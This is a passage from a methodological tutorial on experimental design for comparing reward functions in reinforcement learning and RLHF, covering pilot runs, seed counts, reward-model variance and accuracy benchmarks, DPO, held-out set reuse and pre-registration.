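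The usual solution is a pilot, a small set of runs that measures the variation before the main experiment. But Colas and colleagues show in their 2018 tutorial that a pilot of five runs could easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%. Someone looking for a difference of 0.9 standard deviations would then plan seven runs per arm when 17 are needed. The tutorial recommends at least 20 runs in a pilot, which is more than many experiments have in total.

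Knopov and Shvai suggest a pilot of four to six runs per arm, then calculating the number of runs needed from the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for the true variance. This allows for the uncertainty in the pilot's estimate of the variance. With five pilot runs per arm, it means multiplying the observed variance by 1.74. If the pilot's standard deviation is 5 points and the margin is 3, the number of runs needed per arm rises from 48 to 83.

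They tested this advice on the collection of 1,000 small image classifiers described earlier. They drew a pilot of five runs per arm, calculated the number of runs needed for 80% power, and then drew new runs for the equivalence test. When they used the pilot's own variance in the calculation, the test showed equivalence in only 60% of attempts for a margin of 1 point and 66% for 1.73 points. Using the upper bound instead raised these rates to 78% and 80%. For the smaller margin, it also raised the average total from 77 runs to 121, including the pilot. These results come from a single collection of classifiers, but the pilot's own variance also led to too few runs in simulations with normally distributed scores.

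A pilot can also miss rare failures, just as a small main experiment can.

Experimenters should use the pilot only to estimate the variation between runs. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between the pilot arms has a standard error of 3.2 points, which is too large for planning. The formula should instead use the smallest difference that matters. Experimenters should also exclude the pilot runs from the final test, because otherwise the test would reuse data that determined the number of runs.

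The equivalence formula is unreliable when each arm has very few runs, even with the correction for an estimated standard deviation. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with two runs per arm, it predicted almost no power in cases where the actual power reached 18%. With three runs, its predictions were sometimes 17 percentage points too low and sometimes 5 points too high. With five or more runs, it was accurate to within 2.5 points wherever it predicted a power of at least 20%. Knopov and Shvai therefore advise training at least five runs per arm, even when the formula gives a smaller number.

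Five runs are often too few. In one comparison, ten pairs of runs showed that two optimisers were equivalent to within 1 point, but only 7% of the subsets of five pairs would have shown this.

### What pairing saves

If the scores of paired runs have a correlation of ρ and both arms vary equally, the variance of the difference within a pair is 2τ²(1 − ρ). The required number of pairs is therefore the earlier number of runs per arm multiplied by 1 − ρ. For a standard deviation of 5 points:

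| Correlation between paired runs | Pairs to detect 3 points | Pairs to show equivalence within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 62 | 67 |
| 0 | 44 | 48 |
| 0.25 | 33 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 12 |

A paired t-test needs about two more pairs than the table shows, because it estimates the variation from fewer independent numbers.

A correlation of 0.5 between paired runs halves the number of runs needed, but experimenters can't count on getting one that high. The higher of the two correlations in Mao and colleagues' paired runs was 0.13, which would reduce the number of pairs needed from 44 to 38. Knopov and Shvai found correlations from −0.51 to 0.80 in six comparisons of training methods. In two of these comparisons, the correlations were −0.23 and −0.44, so pairing would increase the number of runs a new experiment needs, from 14 to 18 per arm in the first and from 10 to 14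 in the second. These two correlations come from only ten pairs each and could be due to chance.

The safest assumption for planning is a correlation of zero. If the pilot runs are paired, the experimenter can also calculate the standard deviation of the within-pair differences, which already reflects any correlation, and apply the same kind of upper bound to it.

### Seed counts in published experiments

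Many experiments in reinforcement learning have used too few runs to detect anything but large differences. In 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* criticised papers for averaging fewer than five runs or reporting only the best ones. According to Colas and colleagues' 2018 tutorial, the 2017 paper and every paper it reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

In the 2017 study's best-known example, described in the first section, two groups of five identically configured runs differed significantly. Colas and colleagues got a similar result in 2018 when they compared the final scores of two groups of five runs. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, although both groups used the same algorithm with the same settings.

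To measure how often false positives occur, Colas and colleagues repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups. Welch's test gave false positives only slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time, even for small groups. With a sound test, the main risks of using few runs are therefore missing real differences and overestimating those that reach significance.

More recently, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how confidence intervals narrow with more seeds in *CRAX*, a benchmark for simulated robots that have to complete tasks within safety limits. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so the team used ten.

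This pattern appears in almost any experiment, so it does not show that ten runs are enough. The 95% interval for one arm's average extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side with three runs, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with 20. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the interval from ten runs still extends 3.6 points to each side. Whether that is precise enough depends on how large a difference matters.

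### When the runs are too expensive

Few teams can afford to train a large language model 96 times to show equivalence within 3 points. They have several cheaper options, but most weaken the conclusion or change the question.

Using a smaller model allows more runs with the same compute, but the result may not apply to the large model. The coin-flip experiments showed that the effect of a reward can change completely between models. A few runs on the large model can reveal a big difference from the small model's results, but they can't confirm that the effect is the same size in both. Shortening the runs also allows more of them, but the result may not apply to full-length training because short runs favour rewards that agents learn from quickly.

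A team can also try to make training less variable. Verma found that storing a model's weights at 4-bit precision cut the run-to-run standard deviation to about a third of its original value, which reduced the number of runs needed for one claim from 56 to about seven. This again changes what the team is testing, because the comparison now concerns training at low precision. Making the evaluation more consistent, by fixing the sampling settings and using more questions, is less likely to change what is tested, but it helps only if the evaluation causes much of the variation.

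A wider margin requires fewer runs but supports a weaker claim. With 16 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 5 points, a team can expect to show equivalence only within about 5.2 points. The decision at stake should normally determine the margin, but Knopov and Shvai note that the psychologist Daniël Lakens accepts a margin based on available resources when nobody can justify a better one. A team that sets its margin this way should say so and should not describe a difference of 5 points as unimportant.

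In a sequential design, a team analyses the data after each batch of runs and can stop early if the result is clear. If the team tests three times at equal intervals and stops as soon as a p-value is below 0.05, its risk of a false positive rises to about 11%. Lowering the threshold to about 0.022 for each test brings the risk back to 5%. For the 3-point difference that needs 44 runs per arm in a fixed design, this sequential design could need up to 51 per arm. On average it would need about 36 if the difference is real and about 50 if there is none.

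*AdaStop* (2023) is a sequential method designed for reinforcement learning. It uses permutation tests and can compare several agents at once while controlling for the number of comparisons. The batches must not be too small, because a permutation test with four runs per arm can't give a p-value below 0.029 and so could never meet a stopping threshold of 0.022.

Stopping an experiment early makes the estimated difference too large on average, because the experiment is more likely to stop when the observed difference is large by chance. Ordinary confidence intervals must also be corrected for early stopping. Showing equivalence with runs added in batches requires a sequential equivalence test. Knopov and Shvai list sequential designs as future work.

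Several laboratories can split the training runs and pool their results. Each laboratory should train agents with both reward functions and calculate its own difference, because otherwise differences in software or hardware could look like an effect of the reward. Suppose six laboratories each train eight runs per reward function, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points. If the true difference were the same in every laboratory, the standard error of the average difference would be 1.0 point. If it varied between laboratories with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error would be 1.3 points.

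The pooled result is an average over the participating laboratories and may not apply to any one of them. It also becomes biased if laboratories share only the results they like, so before starting they should commit to contributing every run.

A team that can't use any of these options can do as many runs as its budget allows and accept an inconclusive result. The conclusion is still valid as long as the team reports the confidence interval and doesn't present the result as evidence of equivalence. The standard deviation from these runs can help the next team plan a larger experiment.

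## Comparing reward models learned from preferences

The formulas for the number of runs treat each reward function as fixed. But retraining a reward model on the same preference data with a new seed produces a slightly different network, and agents trained on the two networks may turn out differently. "Reward A" can therefore mean either one particular network or the recipe that produces such networks, which consists of the preference data, the base model and the training settings.

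### One network or the recipe behind it

*EnGRICH* (2026) compares four ways of training a reward model. It trains agents on one frozen reward model from each method and keeps the starting model, prompts, settings and generation budget the same. This is a well-controlled comparison of the four reward models but weaker evidence about the methods, because each method might have produced a better or worse reward model with another seed.

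Training more agents on the same reward model does not show how much the results would change if the reward model were trained again. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) averages three runs for each of several training algorithms, but every algorithm that needs a reward model uses the same one, so the spread of the three runs does not include this variation.

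| Design | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One reward model per arm, several agents trained on each | This network trains better agents than that one |
| Several reward models per recipe, each with a new seed | This recipe works better, given the same preference data |
| Several reward models per recipe, each with newly collected preferences | Collecting and learning from preferences in this way works better |

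A company that will keep using one finished reward model needs only the first design. A researcher who recommends a training method to others needs the second or third, because readers will train their own reward models.

Suppose an arm has *m* reward models from the same recipe and *k* agents trained on each. The variance of the arm's average is

σ²(RM)/m + σ²(policy)/(m·k),

where σ(RM) is the standard deviation that comes from retraining the reward model, and σ(policy) is the standard deviation between agents trained on the same one. The following figures are invented for illustration. Success rates run from 0 to 1, σ(RM) is 0.04 and σ(policy) is 0.03.

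| Ten agents trained on | Standard error of the arm's average |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.041 |
| Five reward models, two agents each | 0.020 |
| Ten reward models, one agent each | 0.016 |

With a single reward model, even an unlimited number of agents would leave a standard error of 0.04. The experimenter would not notice, because the ten agents vary only by σ(policy), and a standard error calculated from them would be about 0.01. If both arms used the same recipe, with one reward model and ten agents each, a t-test that treated the agents as independent would give a significant difference in roughly 60% of experiments instead of 5%. The test would be sound for a claim about those two reward models alone, since two reward models from the same recipe can differ.

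For a fixed number of agents, training one agent per reward model always gives the smallest standard error. For a fixed budget, training several agents on each reward model can be better if reward models are expensive. With the invented figures, training a second agent on each reward model reduces the standard error once a reward model costs more than about 3.6 times as much to train as an agent. To estimate how much of the variation comes from each source, the experimenter has to train at least two agents on at least some of the reward models.

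The simplest analysis is to average the results of the agents trained on each reward model and treat these averages as the data. An arm with five reward models and two agents per model then has five data points, and all the tests described earlier apply to them.

### Reward models that agree until an agent optimises them

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed how much reward models trained in the same way can differ. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one on preference data with five more seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the 25 models' accuracy on held-out summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

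The reward models agreed much less about which answer was best. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time, on both the summaries and a dialogue task. As agents were trained by reinforcement learning on one of the reward models, all 25 reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the agents' answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

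Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed with each other more, so retraining only the last stage understates how much results vary when the recipe includes pretraining. Few teams can afford to pretrain a model five times, but a team that always starts from the same public base model doesn't need to repeat pretraining, provided it names that base model in its claim. Because of their shared errors, reward models from the same pretraining run also scored each other's highest-scoring answers too high, compared with reward models from other pretraining runs, so they are poor independent checks on each other.

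### The shortcut of comparing accuracy

Training many agents for each of many reward models is expensive, so developers usually compare the reward models directly. They take pairs of answers where the better one is known and count how often each reward model scores that one higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes this as common practice, although it was still unclear whether this accuracy predicts how good the trained agents will be. Several groups have since trained agents to test this.

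Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared nine public reward models by training an agent with each. Every reward model scored the same 128,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its scores determined the preference pairs used to train a new copy of Llama. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, then cast 12,190 votes on the nine agents and three unmodified models. Of the measures tested, accuracy on human preference pairs best predicted the agents' scores from these votes. The researchers reported a correlation of 0.77 between their own benchmark and those scores. An older benchmark, RewardBench, correlated negatively with them, perhaps partly because the researchers had chosen popular reward models that already did well on it.

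The gaps between the agents were small. Scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, so on the usual scale the best agent would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the model they started from, although the differences were within the voting error. Within one family of reward models, InternLM2-20B identified correct answers more often than InternLM2-7B (63% against 60%), but its agent scored 31 points lower.

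The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain. It comes from only nine agents, which gives a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues used the same nine to determine which of their many measures worked best. They also trained only one agent per reward model, so some of the differences between agents may come from the training seed. The published intervals account only for the limited number of votes.

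Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, got a very different result with PPO. On most of their benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They trained agents on 17 reward models. Each agent started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 54.1 over nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Agents' score after PPO |
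|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the agent's model family, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built from another model, or trained on other prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, produced an agent that barely improved on its starting model. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark scores and agents' scores, calculated from the published table, is 0.72, but it falls to −0.72 when the three that learned from reversed preferences are excluded.

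Among the nine matched reward models, a gap of 19 points on the benchmark made no visible difference to the agents. This does not prove that the nine are equivalent, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint over several settings, which can hide differences. Two of the nine are listed with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, so perhaps only their seeds differ. The agents trained with these two scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap two-thirds as large as the range across all nine.

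### Why accuracy on fixed pairs misses so much

A benchmark's answers usually come from a mix of other models, so a reward model may rank them well but still be unreliable on the answers the agent writes during training.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose the agent writes three answers, ordered here from worst to best. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, ranking every pair correctly. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, ranking one pair incorrectly. If both models use the same overall scale, the second model's scores are about 55 times as spread out and give the agent a clear signal to avoid the worst answer. The first model's scores give hardly any signal, at least with training methods that do not divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

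Razin and colleagues, whose theorem on reward variance came up earlier, tested both problems. They used a large reward model as the true reward and trained five smaller ones on preference labels from it. The five differed in how many of the training prompts had answers generated by the agent's starting model, Pythia-2.8B. The researchers made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows each reward model's average score variance on the starting model's answers and its accuracy on two kinds of answers.

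| Training prompts with the starting model's answers | Variance of scores | Accuracy, starting model's answers | Accuracy, other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The 0% reward model was the least accurate on the answers that the agent actually writes, but an ordinary benchmark would rank it above the other four trained reward models. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind were poor at training agents and tended to cause reward hacking.

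They then trained three agents on each of the six reward models. Training on the squeezed reward, which never ranks a pair wrongly, raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores, but −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting model's own. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to improve agents slowly, and they describe early training. With longer training, agents trained on the imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse.

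High variance alone doesn't make a good reward model. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several starting models on four public reward models. Training on the reward model with the highest variance raised the score it gave the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. Which of the four worked best depended on the starting model, so no single ranking of the reward models could have been right for every starting model.

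### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, including those that have little effect on the trained agent. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that if two reward functions differ only on answers the starting model almost never writes, the agents trained on them stay close together. In the theorem's setting, how rare these answers must be depends exponentially on training time. For example, if rewards differ by up to 1, and the answers' feature vectors and the training time are both set to 1, the disputed answers must start with a combined probability below about one in a million to guarantee that no probability differs by more than one percentage point between the two agents. The theorem is therefore more useful as an explanation than as a test to run before training.

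Some errors in a reward model can even help training. Suppose an agent writes a mediocre answer worth 0.5 points 60% of the time, an excellent one worth 1 point 1% of the time, and answers worth 0 the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.31. In the simplest version of the model that Shang and colleagues analyse, training raises an answer's score inside the network at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That rate is 0.114 for the mediocre answer and 0.007 for the excellent one, so the agent comes to favour the mediocre answer and may keep doing so for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0 points lowers the average to 0.01, so training raises the excellent answer's score and lowers the mediocre one's.

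These proofs assume a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also tested versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually predicted the trained agents' performance better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak.

### Results from 2026

Many newer reward models are generative: a language model writes a verdict and often the reasoning behind it. *R-Align* (2026) trained agents on several of these models and found that the accuracy of the verdicts correlated with the agents' performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%, so the scores barely distinguished them. A second measure, which also considers whether the reasoning is sound, correlated with performance at 0.92 to 0.96.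 This result needs an independent check because *R-Align* proposes both the measure and some of the reward models it compares. A gap between the new models and the older ones could also produce a high correlation even if the measure ranked models poorly within each group.

Which of two reward models produces the better agent can also depend on how long the agent trains. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared a trained judge with an off-the-shelf one, each with 4 billion parameters. When the judges reasoned before answering, the trained judge's agent reached a peak rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the other agent was at 542. This rise and fall resembles the over-optimisation curves discussed earlier. When the judges gave only an answer, the trained judge's agent was ahead throughout. The paper also found that the most accurate version of a judge, among those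 saved during the judge's own training, does not necessarily train the best agent.

### What accuracy is good for

Scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, while training several agents for each of a hundred candidates is impractical. Accuracy on the benchmark also identifies bad reward models, such as the three that learned from reversed preferences. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

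Accuracy also predicts results much better when the reward model only selects among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the picks was 0.87. This procedure trains no agent, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. But a reward model that selects well can still be poor for training, since the one that chose best from the 16 answers was the same one whose agent barely improved under PPO.

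Better benchmarks may predict agents' quality more accurately. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports a significantly higher correlation with agents' quality than other benchmarks, both after PPO and when picking the best of several answers. Developers can also improve their predictions by sampling answers from their own starting model, then measuring the reward model's accuracy on those answers and how much its scores vary for each prompt.

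Even when benchmark scores correlate well with agents' scores, the benchmark ranks many pairs of reward models in the wrong order. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.77 means that, of two randomly chosen reward models, the one that scores higher on the benchmark trains the better agent 78% of the time. With a correlation of 0.38, it does so 62% of the time. These percentages are lower for two reward models with similar accuracy, which are the ones developers most need to compare. A one-point lead in accuracy may be due only to the random seed. Given the standard deviation of 0.8 points that Eisenstein and colleagues measured, two reward models trained with the same recipe would differ by at least one point in more than a third of cases.

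Accuracy can therefore narrow a long list of candidate reward models to a few worth training agents on, especially if the candidates come from the same model family as the agent. Showing that two decent reward models produce different or equivalent agents still requires training the agents. Most of the published evidence that accuracy predicts the results of training comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so accuracy may be a better or worse guide for larger models.

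### Direct preference optimisation

Some methods skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which can be solved for the reward as shown earlier. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the unknown term Z, and the probability that the preferred answer y₊ beats the rejected answer y₋ becomes

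P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋))])).

DPO adjusts the agent π to make P as high as possible on the preference data by minimising the average of −log P. Suppose β is 0.1 and the agent has become twice as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. P is then only 53%, so training continues to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

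DPO has no separate reward to swap, so comparing two DPO arms means comparing datasets or loss functions. With a fixed dataset, the only variance is between DPO runs, and the earlier formulas apply unchanged. If a reward model labelled the data, its seed matters again, because retraining it would change some of the labels. A claim about the recipe then requires several datasets, each labelled by a separately trained reward model.

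Frick and colleagues used DPO to train the agents they put on Chatbot Arena, and their design isolates the effect of the preference labels. All nine reward models scored the same 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the rejected answer came from a random position in the ranking, the same position for all nine models. The datasets therefore differed only because the reward models ranked the answers differently. A company that compares human with AI ratings should likewise have humans and the AI rate the same pairs. If the AI rated longer answers, or twice as many, the company couldn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of those differences.

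DPO in this form learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas in PPO the reward model scores new answers throughout training. This may be why accuracy predicted the agents' scores better in Frick and colleagues' study than in Malik and colleagues'. Frick and colleagues caution that methods such as PPO may require different things from a reward model. However, the two studies also differ in their reward models, starting models and measures of quality.

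To compare two loss functions, the experimenter should train both arms on the same pairs and tune β separately for each, because the same β can allow very different amounts of change under different losses. The final loss values are not comparable, for the same reason that each agent tends to score higher on its own training reward. Accuracy on held-out pairs is also a poor substitute, because it measures whether the agent has shifted its probabilities towards the better of two given answers, which can happen while the answers it writes itself get worse.

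## Pre-registration and keeping the analysis from being tuned

An experiment comparing two reward functions trains a set of agents on each. Every run has many checkpoints, every checkpoint has scores on several tests, and a few runs have probably crashed. The experimenter has to decide which runs, checkpoints and tests to include in the analysis. If they decide after seeing the scores, they can often get the result they hoped for, sometimes without noticing. Pre-registration guards against this by having the experimenter record these decisions in a dated document before the results exist.

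### Choices that can steer a result

Each of these choices can push a comparison either way.

| Choice | Towards a difference | Towards no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Take the favoured arm's best checkpoint | Take the point where the two learning curves cross |
| Hyperparameters | Tune only the favoured arm | Tune the weaker arm until it catches up |
| Outcome | Report the test with the widest gap | Report a test that nearly every agent passes |
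| Excluded runs | Drop the favoured arm's worst run as "failed" | Drop the runs that are furthest apart |
| Evaluator | Use the judge that likes the favoured arm's style | Use a judge that gives almost every answer the same mark |
| Stopping point | Add runs until p is below 0.05 | Stop while the interval is still wide |
| Margin | Narrow it until a small gap counts as important | Widen it until the interval fits inside |

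The eight runs from the first section gave a gap of 4 points and a p-value of 0.12. Dropping reward A's lowest run and reward B's highest raises the gap to 6.3 points and lowers the p-value to 0.04. Dropping reward A's highest run and reward B's lowest instead shrinks the gap to 1.7 points and raises the p-value to 0.47. An experimenter could probably find an excuse for either exclusion, such as an odd learning curve.

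If two rewards are equivalent and the experimenter tests ten independent outcomes at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The risk is lower when the outcomes measure similar things. Looking at ten plots and testing only the one with the widest gap is as risky as running all ten tests, even though the report contains only one p-value.

The way an outcome is defined also affects how accurate a model appears. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to predict how often people will repost a message on social media. A model that predicts whether a message will get at least ten reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, because very few messages get that many. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation.

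Finding no difference can be even easier, because a weak experiment can miss a real one without any tuning. With three runs per arm, Welch's test usually misses even a true difference of one standard deviation. A coarse measure also hides differences. *Memory or a Clock?* recorded each agent's final success rate and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task. Detecting a 10-point gap between two kinds of agent would take 11 pairs of runs with the success rate and 93 with the verdict. The verdict was mostly noise, and replaying the same saved agents changed it for 8 of 30 runs. A team can also widen the equivalence margin. With a margin of 9 points, even the eight runs would count as equivalent.

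### Two reasonable searches, two verdicts

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that the experimenter chooses and training does not change. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed that two sensible ways of searching for good values can support opposite conclusions. They trained an image classifier with each of three optimisers, the algorithms that turn training errors into changes to the weights. SGD and heavy ball use one learning rate for all the weights. Adam also divides each weight's change by the sum of a constant, ε, and an estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are.

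Their narrow search repeated a well-known comparison from 2017, trying a range of learning rates for each optimiser and leaving Adam's other settings at their defaults. With the best learning rate for each, SGD and heavy ball were more accurate than Adam. When their wide search also varied ε, all three optimisers performed about equally well. This is probably because a very large ε is much bigger than the estimate it is added to, so Adam divides every weight's change by nearly the same number and behaves much like the other two.

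Both searches are easy to defend, since many people use Adam's defaults and many others tune everything they can. The confidence intervals didn't show that the result depended on the search, because they covered only the variation between runs at the chosen settings. The choice of reward weight can cause the same problem. The exploration bonus that Wang and colleagues tested looked very harmful at one weight and harmless at another.

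To find a defence, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that wants to mislead a reader. Within a time budget t, the demon may run any searches it likes, with any ranges and seeds, and delete the records it does not want the reader to see. A procedure is safe if the demon cannot use it to support both a claim p and its opposite:

¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p).

Here B means "the reader concludes", ◇ₜ means "the demon can bring it about within time t", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The defence is to accept p only if the evidence supports it and the demon could not have produced evidence for the opposite. To see why this works, suppose the demon could get a reader who follows this rule to accept p in one case and the opposite in another. Accepting p requires that the demon cannot produce evidence for the opposite, but accepting the opposite requires that it can, which is a contradiction.

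In practice, nobody can list everything a demon could do, so Cooper and colleagues propose a version for random search, which draws settings at random from a chosen distribution. The experimenter runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. This is safe if

R ≥ √(t · exp(γK)/K),

where γ limits how much more likely one permitted distribution can make any setting than another does. A demon with four times the budget requires only twice as many groups. The exponential factor still makes the defence expensive. If t is counted in trials, K is 10 and γ is 0.5, protection against a demon with 10,000 trials takes 386 groups, or 3,860 trials.

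For their own experiment, Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule. They ran 200 trials per optimiser, drew 11 at random, took the majority verdict, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 78.8% of the draws, the verdict was that SGD does not beat Adam, and in 83.2% it was that heavy ball does not beat Adam. With a 75% agreement threshold, both conclusions are accepted. With 80%, only the one about heavy ball is, and with 90%, neither is. The threshold is therefore another choice to fix in advance.

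*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) repeats earlier advice that researchers explain how they chose the search range and extend it until performance starts to get worse. It adds no universal rule, because how sceptical to be depends on the task. For a reward with a bonus, following the advice means trying weights that are clearly too small and too large before choosing one. The defence makes contradictory conclusions less likely, but it cannot guarantee that a conclusion is true.

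### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives an unbiased score only if it has not influenced the agents or the choice between them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to demonstrate the problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numerical attributes and a label set by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the examples for training and held out the rest.

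In one simulation, an analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training half of the data and kept those that correlated with it in the same direction in the held-out half. The analyst then built a classifier that predicted each label by a vote among the 500 strongest attributes. It scored over 63% on the held-out half, about 13 points above chance, because each attribute had been kept partly for happening to fit those same examples, and these small coincidences added up.

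When a team tries many versions of a reward and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score tends to overstate how well the chosen agent performs. Suppose 50 agents would each answer 60% of all possible questions correctly, and their errors on a test of 1,000 questions are independent. The best of the 50 will score about 63.5% on that test, on average, but only 60% on new questions.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. If the training and held-out scores are close, the program returns only the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out set. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the overfitting, and the accuracies it returned were valid to within its tolerance of 4 points. The number of queries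 it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst overfits only a limited number of times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a stricter program that returns only yes or no.

Four points is too coarse for many reward comparisons, so it is simpler to use the held-out set only once, after all choices are final. A team that needs to check results several times can split the set beforehand and use each part once.

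### A model pre-registration

Some journals offer Registered Reports, in which they review a study's plan before the researchers collect any data and promise to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The *Reviewer and Author Guidelines* for Registered Reports list what a plan should contain. The plan below, with invented numbers, applies these ideas to the company that wants to replace human ratings with AI ratings and can accept a loss of at most 1 point.

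| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | With AI ratings, the agent resolves at most 1 percentage point fewer customer questions than with human ratings |
| Arms | One frozen reward model trained on human ratings and one trained on AI ratings of the same answers; the claim covers these two networks |
| Settings | Same starting model and prompts; learning rate and KL weight from eight trials per arm on tuning seeds; 500 updates; last checkpoint |
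| Primary outcome | Share of 5,000 held-out questions resolved, according to a judge model that took no part in training |
| Margin | A loss of 1 point, based on the costs and savings |
| Run count | 30 pairs, for a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points and 80% power; no early stopping |
| Crashes | After a machine failure, restart with the same seed; after three failures, score the last saved checkpoint |
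| Exclusions | None; a run whose training collapses keeps its score |
| Analysis | 90% interval from a paired t-test, calculated by a script whose version the plan names |
| Secondary outcomes | Answer length and refusal rate, with a correction for two tests; neither can change the decision |

The plan also says what the company will conclude from the 90% interval for AI ratings minus human ratings:

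- If the whole interval is above −1, the company switches to AI ratings. It calls them better only if the whole interval is also above zero.
- If the whole interval is below −1, the company keeps human ratings because the loss is too large.
- If the interval contains −1, the result is undecided, and the company keeps human ratings for now.

Without these rules, supporters of AI ratings could call an inconclusive result "no significant loss", and opponents could call it "no evidence of safety".

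The pre-registration needs a rule for crashed runs because the reward function may cause the crashes. If agents trained on AI ratings write longer answers and run out of memory more often, replacing their crashed runs with new seeds would hide a drawback of AI ratings. The guidelines suggest recalling every reason the team has had for discarding data, and they call for if-then rules wherever a later step depends on an earlier result. The company could add that if two or more runs in an arm collapse, it will keep the average and report the failure rate next to it.

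The learning rate in this plan is unknown until tuning ends. Hofman and colleagues solve this problem with a two-part form. The researcher completes the first part, which covers the question, data, measures and baselines, before any training. The researcher completes the second part after tuning but before opening the test set, giving the final settings, any changes to the original plan, and whether anyone has already seen the test data. A reward comparison can use the same two-part form, with every run that counts toward the result starting after the second part is complete.

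### Pilot runs

Pilot runs are allowed, and a plan written without them will probably miss something. They can show how much runs vary, whether the parser works, how much memory a run needs and which learning rates are sensible. They must use different seeds from the main runs and must not use the held-out set.

The final analysis leaves out the pilot runs because they have already influenced the experiment. Suppose the two rewards are equivalent and the runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. A team trains five pilot agents on each reward and continues only if reward A is ahead. In the pilots that lead to a full experiment, A is ahead by about 2.5 points on average. If the team then adds 15 new runs per reward and analyses all 20 together, this selection alone gives A an average lead of 0.6 points.

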